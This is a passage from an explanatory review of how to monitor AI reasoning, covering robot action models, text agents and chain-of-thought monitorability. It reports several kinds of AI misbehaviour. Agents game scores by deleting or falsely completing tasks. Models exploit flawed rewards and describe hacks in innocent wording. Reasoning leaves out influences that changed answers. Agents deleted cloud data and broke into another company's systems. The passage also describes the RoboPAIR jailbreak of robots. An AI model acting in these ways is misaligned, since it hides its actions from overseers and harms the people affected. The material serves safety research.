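A text counts as correct if the images support its claims about the scene and the manoeuvre it proposes is appropriate. TRUST checks for both without access to the trajectory, so it cannot check whether the text matches the trajectory.

To train the value model, the researchers had Alpamayo 1.5 write six texts for each scene and kept the scenes in which the texts contradicted one another. A vision-language model labelled each text as correct or incorrect. The value model then trained on about 49,000 texts, learning to predict each text's label from every partial version of it.

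When V falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the ten most likely next words (strictly, word-pieces):

new probability of a word ∝ old probability × exp(β · (g − ḡ))

Here *g* is the value model's log-odds that the text will turn out correct if that word comes next, and ḡ is the average over the ten candidates. For driving, the researchers set the strength β to 15. Suppose the model gives "accelerate" a probability of 70% and "decelerate" 30%, and the value model estimates that the text has a 50% chance of being correct with "accelerate" and 55% with "decelerate". The log-odds differ by 0.2, so the odds of "decelerate" over "accelerate" are multiplied by exp(3), or about 20, and the probability of "decelerate" rises to 90%. A small error in the value model can therefore reverse the stated decision.

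The value model agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 5, on 88.9% of 730 new texts. Labeling every text correct would have matched the judge on 75.9%. The value model flagged 86.4% of the incorrect texts and 10.3% of the correct ones, so about one flag in four was false.

Steering raised the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts but made 5.6% of the correct ones incorrect. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 of the scenes instead, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. The improvement is similar, but the second judge accepted a smaller share of texts both before and after steering, so the 90% figure depends partly on the judge.

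### Does the robot act on the corrected text?

Correcting a robot's written reasoning prevents harm only if the robot then moves differently. *When Reasoning Helps Action* distinguishes between correctable and actionable reasoning. Reasoning is correctable if a monitor can detect errors in it and improve it while the model is writing. It is actionable if the correction changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction, which requires some causal faithfulness.

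Alpamayo 1.5 met both requirements in a scene with a green light for traffic going straight on and a yellow arrow for the car's own left turn. The model generated a sentence about accelerating because the light was green. When the researchers replaced this with one about stopping for the yellow arrow, the model planned to slow down. The average distance between its best planned path and the driver's recorded path fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m. In VLADriveBench, replacement text also moved this model's plans in the right direction.

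The researchers then ran the steered model on 888 simulated drives. They report the main safety result for a subset of 300 drives in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path.

| Collisions | Without TRUST | With TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| 300 drives in the hard subset | 46 (15.3%) | 32 (10.7%) |
| The other 588 drives | 98 (16.7%) | 104 (17.7%) |
| All 888 drives | 144 (16.2%) | 136 (15.3%) |

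The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, and the middle row is the difference between the other two. The first row shows the reported 30.4% reduction in collisions in the hard subset. Over all the drives, collisions fell by 5.6%, which is not statistically significant, and outside the hard subset they rose slightly. The hard subset wasn't especially dangerous to begin with. The number of drives in that subset in which the car came within half a metre of another road user without a collision rose from 15 to 18.

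Some of the trouble in the first run was chance, so picking drives where that run went badly also makes any second run look better. This probably explains part of the improvement in how closely the car followed the recorded path. It explains the change in collisions less convincingly, because the drives weren't picked for those. The researchers also tested a simpler method that writes four complete texts and uses the one the value model rates highest. It left the number of collisions in the subset at 46.

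TRUST may have helped by making the car generally more cautious. In the subset, statements about braking more than doubled, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car exceeded the recorded driver's speed by an average of 2.27 m/s, down from 2.57 m/s. Adding the same number of braking statements at random moments would show how much of the benefit comes from correcting the text and how much from driving more slowly.

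TRUST would also be too slow for a real car. One planning step took 2.27 seconds on a fast graphics processor, 81% longer than without steering. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 34 m in that time.

With DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model, by contrast, correcting the text did not raise the success rate. TRUST corrected the text just as well, raising the share of correct claims about what the gripper was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of sensible choices about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 attempts, the success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, about as random reshuffling would. Each stretch of ten movements took 4.4 seconds to compute.

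The gripper's movements suggest why. When the unsteered model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the missing movements may not be errors, since an arm has to reach an object before it can grasp it. The opposite movements are harder to explain that way. After text about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. With TRUST, the fingers moved as stated in 14.0% of cases and the opposite way in 10.4%, a modest change that didn't help the arm finish its tasks.

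Flagged text could still warn an operator that something is wrong, even if the text doesn't guide the arm. The paper doesn't report whether attempts with flagged text failed more often, so we don't know how useful such a warning would be for this arm.

### Rules that test only the action

A safety check can also ignore the robot's reasons altogether. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017, defines an envelope of safe distances for driving. A car must stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can:

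d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ the car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, so *a* is the most the car might accelerate before it reacts, *b* the least it will brake after reacting and *B* the most the other vehicle could brake. If both travel at 15 m/s, the car reacts in half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the distance is 15 m. A monitor can reject any planned trajectory that brings the car closer than this, regardless of the accompanying text. Yu and colleagues mention a related design, in which a monitor compares the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and hands control to a simpler backup controller if they conflict.

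Household robots need rules about objects as well as distances. *RoboSafe* (2025) presents a guardrail, a program that inspects each proposed action and can block it. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, a description of the scene and the action, but not the robot's reasons. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes short rules as Python code, which the computer then runs. A rule might forbid turning on the microwave while a fork is inside.

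Other rules cover the order of actions. Some require a step before an action, such as taking out the fork, and some require a step afterwards, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks such a rule, the guardrail inserts the missing step into its plan.

The researchers tested RoboSafe in a simulated home with three robot-control programs built on GPT-4o. The table gives averages over the three programs, including averages for two rival guardrails.

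| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| AgentSpec (fixed rules written by people) | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

ThinkSafe looked safe because it blocked nearly everything, including harmless tasks. RoboSafe did far better on those, though its starting examples came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, which probably helped. RoboSafe did worse when the danger lay in a long sequence of actions. Only 37% of the plans for such tasks were safe with RoboSafe, up from 10% without a guardrail.

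*RoboSafe* reports that checking and executing an action takes 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds without a guardrail. Gemini could hardly examine a scene and write a rule in the extra 0.02 seconds, so the reported time probably includes running the finished rule but not writing it. The researchers also tested the guardrail on a real arm with two dangerous tasks, and it stopped the arm both times. In one task, the arm had already picked up a knife but hadn't begun to swing it.

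A learned filter can replace written rules. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes one that rates each proposed sequence of movements before a simulated arm carries it out. In a test on tabletop tasks, it let through 2% of invalid actions.

Ignoring the robot's reasons clearly helps when someone is trying to misuse the robot. Qin and colleagues describe an attack called RoboPAIR, whose prompts got a self-driving language model and two robots to accept harmful commands in every scenario tried. The same prompts could make a model write innocent reasons for a harmful action, and a monitor that relied on those reasons might approve the action. A defence called RoboGuard, which uses a separate model, out of the attacker's reach, to derive its safety rules, reduced the success rate of such attacks from 92.3% to 2.3%.

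### Failures that each check misses

Rules about actions don't test whether the robot is doing its job. Taking the cream cheese is safe, so there would be no reason for RoboSafe to block it. The checks differ as follows, assuming each works as designed.

| Failure | Movements against text (SEAL) | Text against scene (TRUST) | Action-only rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text correctly names the soup, but the arm is about to take the cream cheese | Catches it | Misses it | Miss it |
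| The text says that the road is clear, and the car plans to drive into a pedestrian | Misses it | Catches it | Catch it if the sensors detect the pedestrian |
| The text says to stop for a pedestrian, but the car plans to drive on | Catches it | Misses it | Catch it if the sensors detect the pedestrian |
| The car brakes for a red light, but the text gives a non-existent speed bump as the reason | Misses it | Catches it | Miss it |
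| The arm fetches the soup but passes too close to somebody's face | Misses it | Misses it | Catch it if a rule covers distance from people |
| The plan is good, but the can slips out of the gripper | Misses it unless the simulation predicts the slip | Misses it | Miss it |

SEAL can even make the second failure worse. If the text describes the road as clear, a filter that enforces the text would reject any plan to brake. Checking the text first, as TRUST does, would reduce this risk.

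Rules about actions depend on what the robot perceives. In Tempe, a distance rule that relied on the software's perception of the woman would have allowed the car's path until shortly before the impact. An independent sensor helps more here than a better rule.

None of the checks shows that the text caused the action. TRUST comes closest, because it changes the text and leaves the model to act on it, but an operator still has to run the intervention test to find out whether the model acted on the new text.

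A can may still slip after a plan has passed its check, which is a reason to keep watching the robot. Qin and colleagues describe a robot system, Physical Agency, that measures how far apart its fingers are after each grasp. If they have closed on nothing, the system overrides its own report that the grasp succeeded.

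## How does monitoring robot reasoning differ from monitoring a text agent?

A text agent is a language model that acts through a computer by reading files, running commands, editing code and sending messages. It usually writes out some reasoning before it acts. Most research on monitoring written reasoning is about text agents, so it matters how much of that research applies to robots.

Monitoring a robot's reasoning differs less from monitoring a text agent's than it might seem. The computation behind a robot's motion is as hidden as a language model's, since both happen in large networks whose internal numbers have no labels. A text agent's actions can also be observed through logs of its commands, file changes and messages, which can be more exact than a video of a robot arm.

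| | Text agent | Robot with a reasoning VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | Commands, their results, file changes and messages | Planned trajectories, sensor data and video |
| Who can see an action | The operator, and sometimes the owner of the affected computer | The operator and any bystander |
| Form of one action | A named command, such as deleting a file | A row of positions or accelerations |
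| Speed | Almost instant, but a command can usually wait | Slower, but a moving machine often can't wait |
| Repeating an episode | Exact in a closed test environment, approximate with outside services | Exact in a simulator, approximate in the physical world |
| Undoing harm | Possible for a deleted file with a backup, impossible for leaked data | Possible for a misplaced object, impossible for an injury |
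| Need for written reasoning | High for long problems, but falling in the newest models | Low in most tasks that researchers have tested |

A text agent has no bystanders to see what it does, so outsiders depend on its developer for information about its actions as well as its reasoning. Developers share only part of what they know. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how readable a model's reasoning is and how well monitors work on it. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four.

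### What a log of commands reveals

A robot can report a successful grasp when its fingers have closed on nothing, and a text agent can report work it hasn't done. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, studied such cases with a clerical task in which an agent had to match orders to delivery records. The agent could see its score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could raise this score by doing the work, but also by removing orders from the list or marking them complete without matching them.

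Three scripted episodes with six orders each ended with a score of 100%, though only three orders were right in each. In the first, the agent tried all six and made mistakes. In the second, it matched three and marked all six complete. In the third, it matched three and removed the others from the list. The score is the same for honest failure and cheating, just as a robot can make the same reach for different goals. The log distinguishes them because removing an order is a named command. To test whether a trick had raised the score, Kezendirane reversed it in the final records and recalculated. Restoring the three removed orders lowers the score to 50%, while the honest failure contains no trick to reverse.

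A check with two simple rules caught all 14 cheating attempts in 60 episodes from a small language model, and flagged one of 35 honest failures. Rules did much worse on cars in DriveAlignBench, where actions are given as positions instead of names. Lane data helped the judges there, and Kezendirane similarly gave the monitors a list of the changes each command had made. With one prompt, a small monitor then caught 13 cheating attempts instead of 10, but its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20. The commands already had names, so the extra data may mostly have given a weak judge more to misread.

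A monitor can misjudge an action even when the action is easy to read. In another set of scripted episodes, the agent added orders from outside the task to its list and completed them, which also raised its score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a stronger monitor, usually described this correctly but flagged none of 25 such episodes, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The small monitor flagged all 25 when it had the full log, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. No log shows whether the agent took a shortcut on purpose or misunderstood the task, and Kezendirane's labels don't distinguish between the two.

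A program can also check named actions while the agent is still reasoning. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two small language models to name their chosen action, after a special marker, whenever that choice changed. In one test, the agent had to reach objects in a grid world while avoiding hazards such as lava. If the agent settled on an unsafe move, a rule-based monitor could substitute the last safe move the agent had named. This recovered a safe move from 80% of the reasoning texts that would have ended in an unsafe one, and raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. Language models struggled to spot the unsafe moves in the same test.

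In a grid, "move left" describes the whole move, but "pick up the soup" doesn't specify the path of a robot's arm. The same method could therefore stop a robot from picking up a forbidden object, but not from reaching too close to somebody's face.

### Waiting, repeating and undoing

Developers could check most of a text agent's commands before they run, even with a slow monitor. If an operator holds a command to delete a folder, the folder will still be there a minute later, whereas a moving car may hit something before a slow check finishes. In practice, some review happens after a command has run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all tool use by Astra, the company's flagship model, inside OpenAI and pages people who can stop the work. A harmful command may already have run by then.

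Text agents have done damage before anyone reviewed their actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not learn that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

Backups can reverse some of the harm a text agent does, such as deleting a database, but they can't undo the leak of a password or private records. Such a leak is as irreversible as a robot breaking a vase, though a robot can also injure someone nearby.

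The easiest way to study rare failures is to run the same episode many times, which is much easier with a text agent than with a robot. Kezendirane replayed every recorded action in a fresh copy of the test environment and required every result and the final state to match the original. This works because the environment contains only the task's records and ten tools. If an agent uses the internet or a company's servers, those will have changed since the first run, so a replay may give different results.

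OpenAI took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had a model produce that turn again while a language model imitated the tools' responses. When a judge had to pick the real episode from a pair, it chose the imitation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for perfect imitations. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 runs of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

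At Astra's flag rate, a test of 1,000 episodes would have a 53% chance of containing no flags. A robot arm that needs a minute per attempt, including the time to reset the table, would take about 38 days of continuous running to complete 54,218 attempts. Simulators are faster and can restore a scene exactly, but they may leave out the friction or the slipping can that causes the failure. An engineer can also feed a robot's recorded camera images back into its network with the same random numbers and get the same plan, but this doesn't reproduce what happened on the table.

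### Does reading the reasoning help?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) makes the case for reading a model's reasoning. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it writes, so when a problem needs a longer chain of steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text serves as its working memory, and people can mostly read it because the model learned from human writing.

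The paper calls this opportunity fragile because a developer's training or design choices could remove it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) likewise warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity to monitor a model's reasoning.

In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for measuring how well the approach works. A model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what it did. Some tests ask whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, some ask which steps the model took, and others ask about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated. The score rewards a monitor for catching cases and for leaving innocent ones alone. In its basic form, it is

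g-mean² = share of real cases flagged × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Current reasoning models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall, equivalent to about 87% on both shares.

OpenAI used these tests to compare three kinds of monitor on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each monitor received the original task, along with the model's reasoning, its actions and answers, or all of these. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that couldn't, and scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning.

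Actions alone don't always reveal a model's intent, partly because the same action can have an innocent or a suspicious cause. OpenAI expects actions to be enough to detect many highly destructive acts, but not to detect a model that deliberately does poor research, since its work looks like that of a less capable model. Similarly, a clumsy robot may be failing on purpose or may lack the skill. There is still no equivalent comparison for cars.

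The advantage is shrinking in the newest model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning text, which is sometimes missing entirely. Much of the gap closed when the lengths were equal, but it remained in a test on health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent medical justification.

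A model's wording can also make misconduct harder to recognise. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was getting round a restriction, while Astra often described the same trick as ordinary code tidying. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the monitor that read only actions. In two tests, including the one with the patient's opinion, Astra's final answers cited the hint more often, which is a real gain in openness. In a third, it scored higher because it concealed confidential figures more clumsily. The monitor with access to everything generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

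In these tests, a company evaluated its own models and used one of them as the monitor. Astra's less readable reasoning would make it harder for a monitor to detect misbehavior, but it doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more. OpenAI describes Astra as better behaved than the model before it.

Training can unintentionally weaken reasoning as evidence. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on a reward they could earn without doing the task properly exploited that flaw in at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of two other kinds of task. Monitors that read the models' reasoning reached a g-mean² of 0.34 at best, not far above chance. A more capable monitor raised the scores by only about 0.1, because the reasoning often contained no sign of the exploit. The best result came partly from reasoning that included a draft of the final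 answer, which let the monitor see the suspicious output itself. The agreement rewards that developers use for driving models could cause a similar problem if the models learn to write text that matches the motion without influencing it.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Many tests of text agents instruct the model to hide something, which nobody normally does with a robot. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared such instructions with influences that arise without them.

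In one test, the model had to choose between two everyday options, such as two flights. The researchers recorded its choice, then asked again with an irrelevant detail that favoured the other option, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. They either mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. A monitor built on GPT-5 then checked the model's reasoning for the detail's influence. In the other tests, the model rated essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing, answered difficult multiple-choice questions, or freely chose a software library for a program.

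The table gives the share of changed answers or ratings in which the monitor found the influence, across seven reasoning models.

| Task | Detail in passing | Instruction to use and conceal it | Detail in passing, plus advice to focus on what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two options | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Give a rating | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 5% for six models, 75% for the seventh | 60% | Not tested |
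| Choose a software library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

In the multiple-choice test, the detail was that the correct answers in the worked examples were all in the same position. Models followed this pattern and then justified their answers using the content of the question.

Telling models to conceal an influence often made it easier to find, because they discussed the instruction in their reasoning. A passing remark changed the answers but left much less trace in the reasoning. The result in the last column is the most worrying for developers. When the prompt told a model to focus on practical matters such as price and timing, the remark still changed its choices almost as often, but its explanations almost never mentioned it.

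These figures probably overstate the monitor's ability, since it was told exactly which detail to look for. But for three of the models, all from Anthropic, the monitor received only a summary of the reasoning, and the full text might have contained more. People who labelled 120 cases without seeing the monitor's verdicts agreed with it 88% of the time.

A robot is more like a text agent influenced by a passing remark than one following an instruction. A camera image contains hundreds of details, and nobody tells the robot to hide their effect. If an arm reaches for a certain spot because something useful was there in training, there is no instruction that could show up in its reasoning text. The monitor also has to guess which detail matters, or compare the text with the whole image.

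A suspected influence is easier to isolate in text. Duzan and Stickland could delete a remark and leave every other word unchanged. To test whether a pedestrian made a car brake, an engineer has to edit the person and their shadow out of every frame, and the edit itself may affect the network. If a robot is working at a real table, the engineer can remove an object by hand, but other things may move or the light may change.

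### When the task needs the words

If written reasoning reveals most when a model needs it, monitors should do better when an influence takes several steps to work out. Duzan and Stickland tested this by splitting the remark about the airline into a chain of facts. In a simplified version, the airline is linked to a parent company, the parent company is linked to a contractor, and the contractor withheld overtime pay. The actual chains were longer, with their links scattered through the prompt. The researchers confirmed that the models could connect each option to its fact with reasoning but mostly failed without it.

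For remarks that could be rewritten this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. Making the reasoning necessary therefore helped a great deal, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. A model may have to write to solve the problem and still leave out the part that a monitor is looking for.

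Stronger models also depend less on written reasoning. Most models in the experiment needed it for a chain of six links, but the researchers had to use 15 links for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which could handle shorter chains internally. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. Results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long a person would need, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer this setting to customers, but the ability means that a short or empty reasoning text no longer implies that the model did little thinking.

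A VLA can close a gripper on a can without writing any text, and its camera shows where the can is at every step, so it has little need to use text as memory. In the SEAL tests, π0, which writes no text, did almost as well on familiar tasks as the reasoning VLA without its check, but much worse on new combinations of skills. The two models differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that text matters most when the robot has to work out an unfamiliar sequence of steps.

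A developer could adopt the test that Duzan and Stickland used on their chains and run each robot task with and without written reasoning. If the robot succeeds far less often without the text, a monitor has good reason to read the text closely. If its success rate barely changes, the text may still be accurate, but the robot can produce the motion without it. Even a large drop wouldn't prove that the robot follows the meaning of its text, since the network may fail just because its usual input is missing.

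### Reasoning in vectors

Some developers have begun to let models reason in vectors (lists of numbers passed between parts of a network) instead of words. Every neural network uses vectors internally, but the new designs use them for more of the work that a model would otherwise do in writing.

One design for language models is the looped transformer. An ordinary transformer, the standard kind of language model, sends each word through a stack of processing layers once. A looped one sends it through the same stack several times, which adds computation without adding stored parameters:

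effective depth = number of layers × number of loops

One version of Ouro, an open looped model, has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, for an effective depth of 192. A model that does more computation for each word could need fewer written steps.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether this makes the reasoning less revealing. They put a hint in the prompt, often the correct answer in the form of a user's guess, and asked a monitor whether the text showed the model relying on it. First they estimated how many correct answers the hint must account for:

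R = [P(correct | hint) − P(correct | no hint)] / P(correct | hint)

If a model is right 80% of the time with a hint and 20% without it, at least 75% of its correct answers with the hint depend on the hint. The monitorability score is the share of correct answers that the monitor attributes to the hint, divided by this minimum share, with a maximum of 1. A monitor that attributed 60% of the correct answers to the hint would score 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every correct answer to the hint would score 1.

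Doubling Ouro's loops from four to eight lowered the score on three of eight tasks when the prompt told the model not to mention the hint. On logic puzzles, the smaller version's score fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. In a comparison where the models weren't told to conceal anything, another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, averaged 81.35%, while six ordinary models scored between 67% and 77%. Those models differ in training as well as design, and all the looped ones are small, so the results may not hold for larger systems. But they do show that looping doesn't automatically make a model's text useless to a monitor.

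*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports a similar result for a diffusion language model, which refines many words at once instead of writing them one after another. The diffusion model was about as monitorable as its ordinary counterpart, although its written reasoning was shorter.

According to Fortune (2026), reports that Astra uses a looped design alarmed AI safety experts. Several worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

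In robotics, there is a technical reason to stop reasoning in words altogether. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that text is too coarse for controlling movement. A sentence like "first finish one subtask, then the next" stays the same while the robot makes many small movements, so it does little to help choose any one of them. Text also can't easily express the exact angle of a wrist.

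Their model works through a fixed set of "continuous thoughts", which are vectors that it never turns into text:

1. The model computes the thoughts one after another from the camera images and the instruction, and each can draw on those before it.
2. An encoder compresses them into a shared code.
3. A decoder expands the code again, and the part of the model that generates movement uses the result for the whole stretch of motion.
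4. During training, a second copy of the model decodes the same code and has to predict the demonstrated movement from it.

The last step, which the researchers call self-verification, tests whether a second copy of the model can use the thoughts, not whether a person can check them. Because the second copy is a running average of the first, it may well be able to interpret a code that an unrelated network could not.

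The model did improve the robots' performance. Its average success rate on subtasks was 40.4% higher than that of π0.5, a successor of π0, on one real robot and 26.3% higher on another. In simulation, most of its gain over π0.5 came in tests where the researchers changed the layout or the goal. Success rose from 26.8% to 39.3% with moved objects and from 24.8% to 37.1% with altered tasks. A developer who only wants a capable robot would be reluctant to give up that improvement for sentences that may not affect the robot's motion.

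### What people can check without text

Without stated reasoning, an observer can't test grounding or consistency in the way they would for sentences. There is no claim about the soup to compare with the table, no announced manoeuvre to compare with the path, and no stated goal to narrow down what a reach might be for. Observers can still compare the motion with the user's instruction, check planned actions against safety rules and look at the result. For a text agent, they can still read the log of commands. OpenAI considers these methods adequate for many blatant harms but inadequate for subtle ones.

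Engineers with access to the network can also test whether the vectors affect the action by swapping them between two runs that start from the same scene, one with the instruction to fetch the soup and the other to fetch the butter. If the soup run receives the butter run's vectors and the arm goes to the butter, the vectors influence the choice of object. If the arm still goes to the soup, the instruction or the images probably determine the choice directly, which is possible in this design because the part that generates movement receives both along with the vectors. The swap resembles replacing a sentence in a text agent's reasoning, except that nobody can write a new vector by hand and know what it means.

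Another approach is to train a small program, called a probe, to predict something a person cares about from the vectors, such as which object the arm will grasp. The prediction is in plain terms, and engineers can check it against the arm's next movement. They can also test the probe on thousands of recorded runs before relying on it. OpenAI lists monitoring internal activity among the alternatives it is investigating for language models.

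A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason, though. If the vectors contain the position of every object on the table, the probe may learn to predict the target from the layout, as a person could from the camera image, while the network chooses it in some other way. Engineers can check for this by changing the part of the vectors that the probe relies on and seeing whether the arm's target changes too. They also need runs in which the layout doesn't indicate the target, such as two cans at equal distances, because the probe can predict the target in those runs only by detecting the network's choice.
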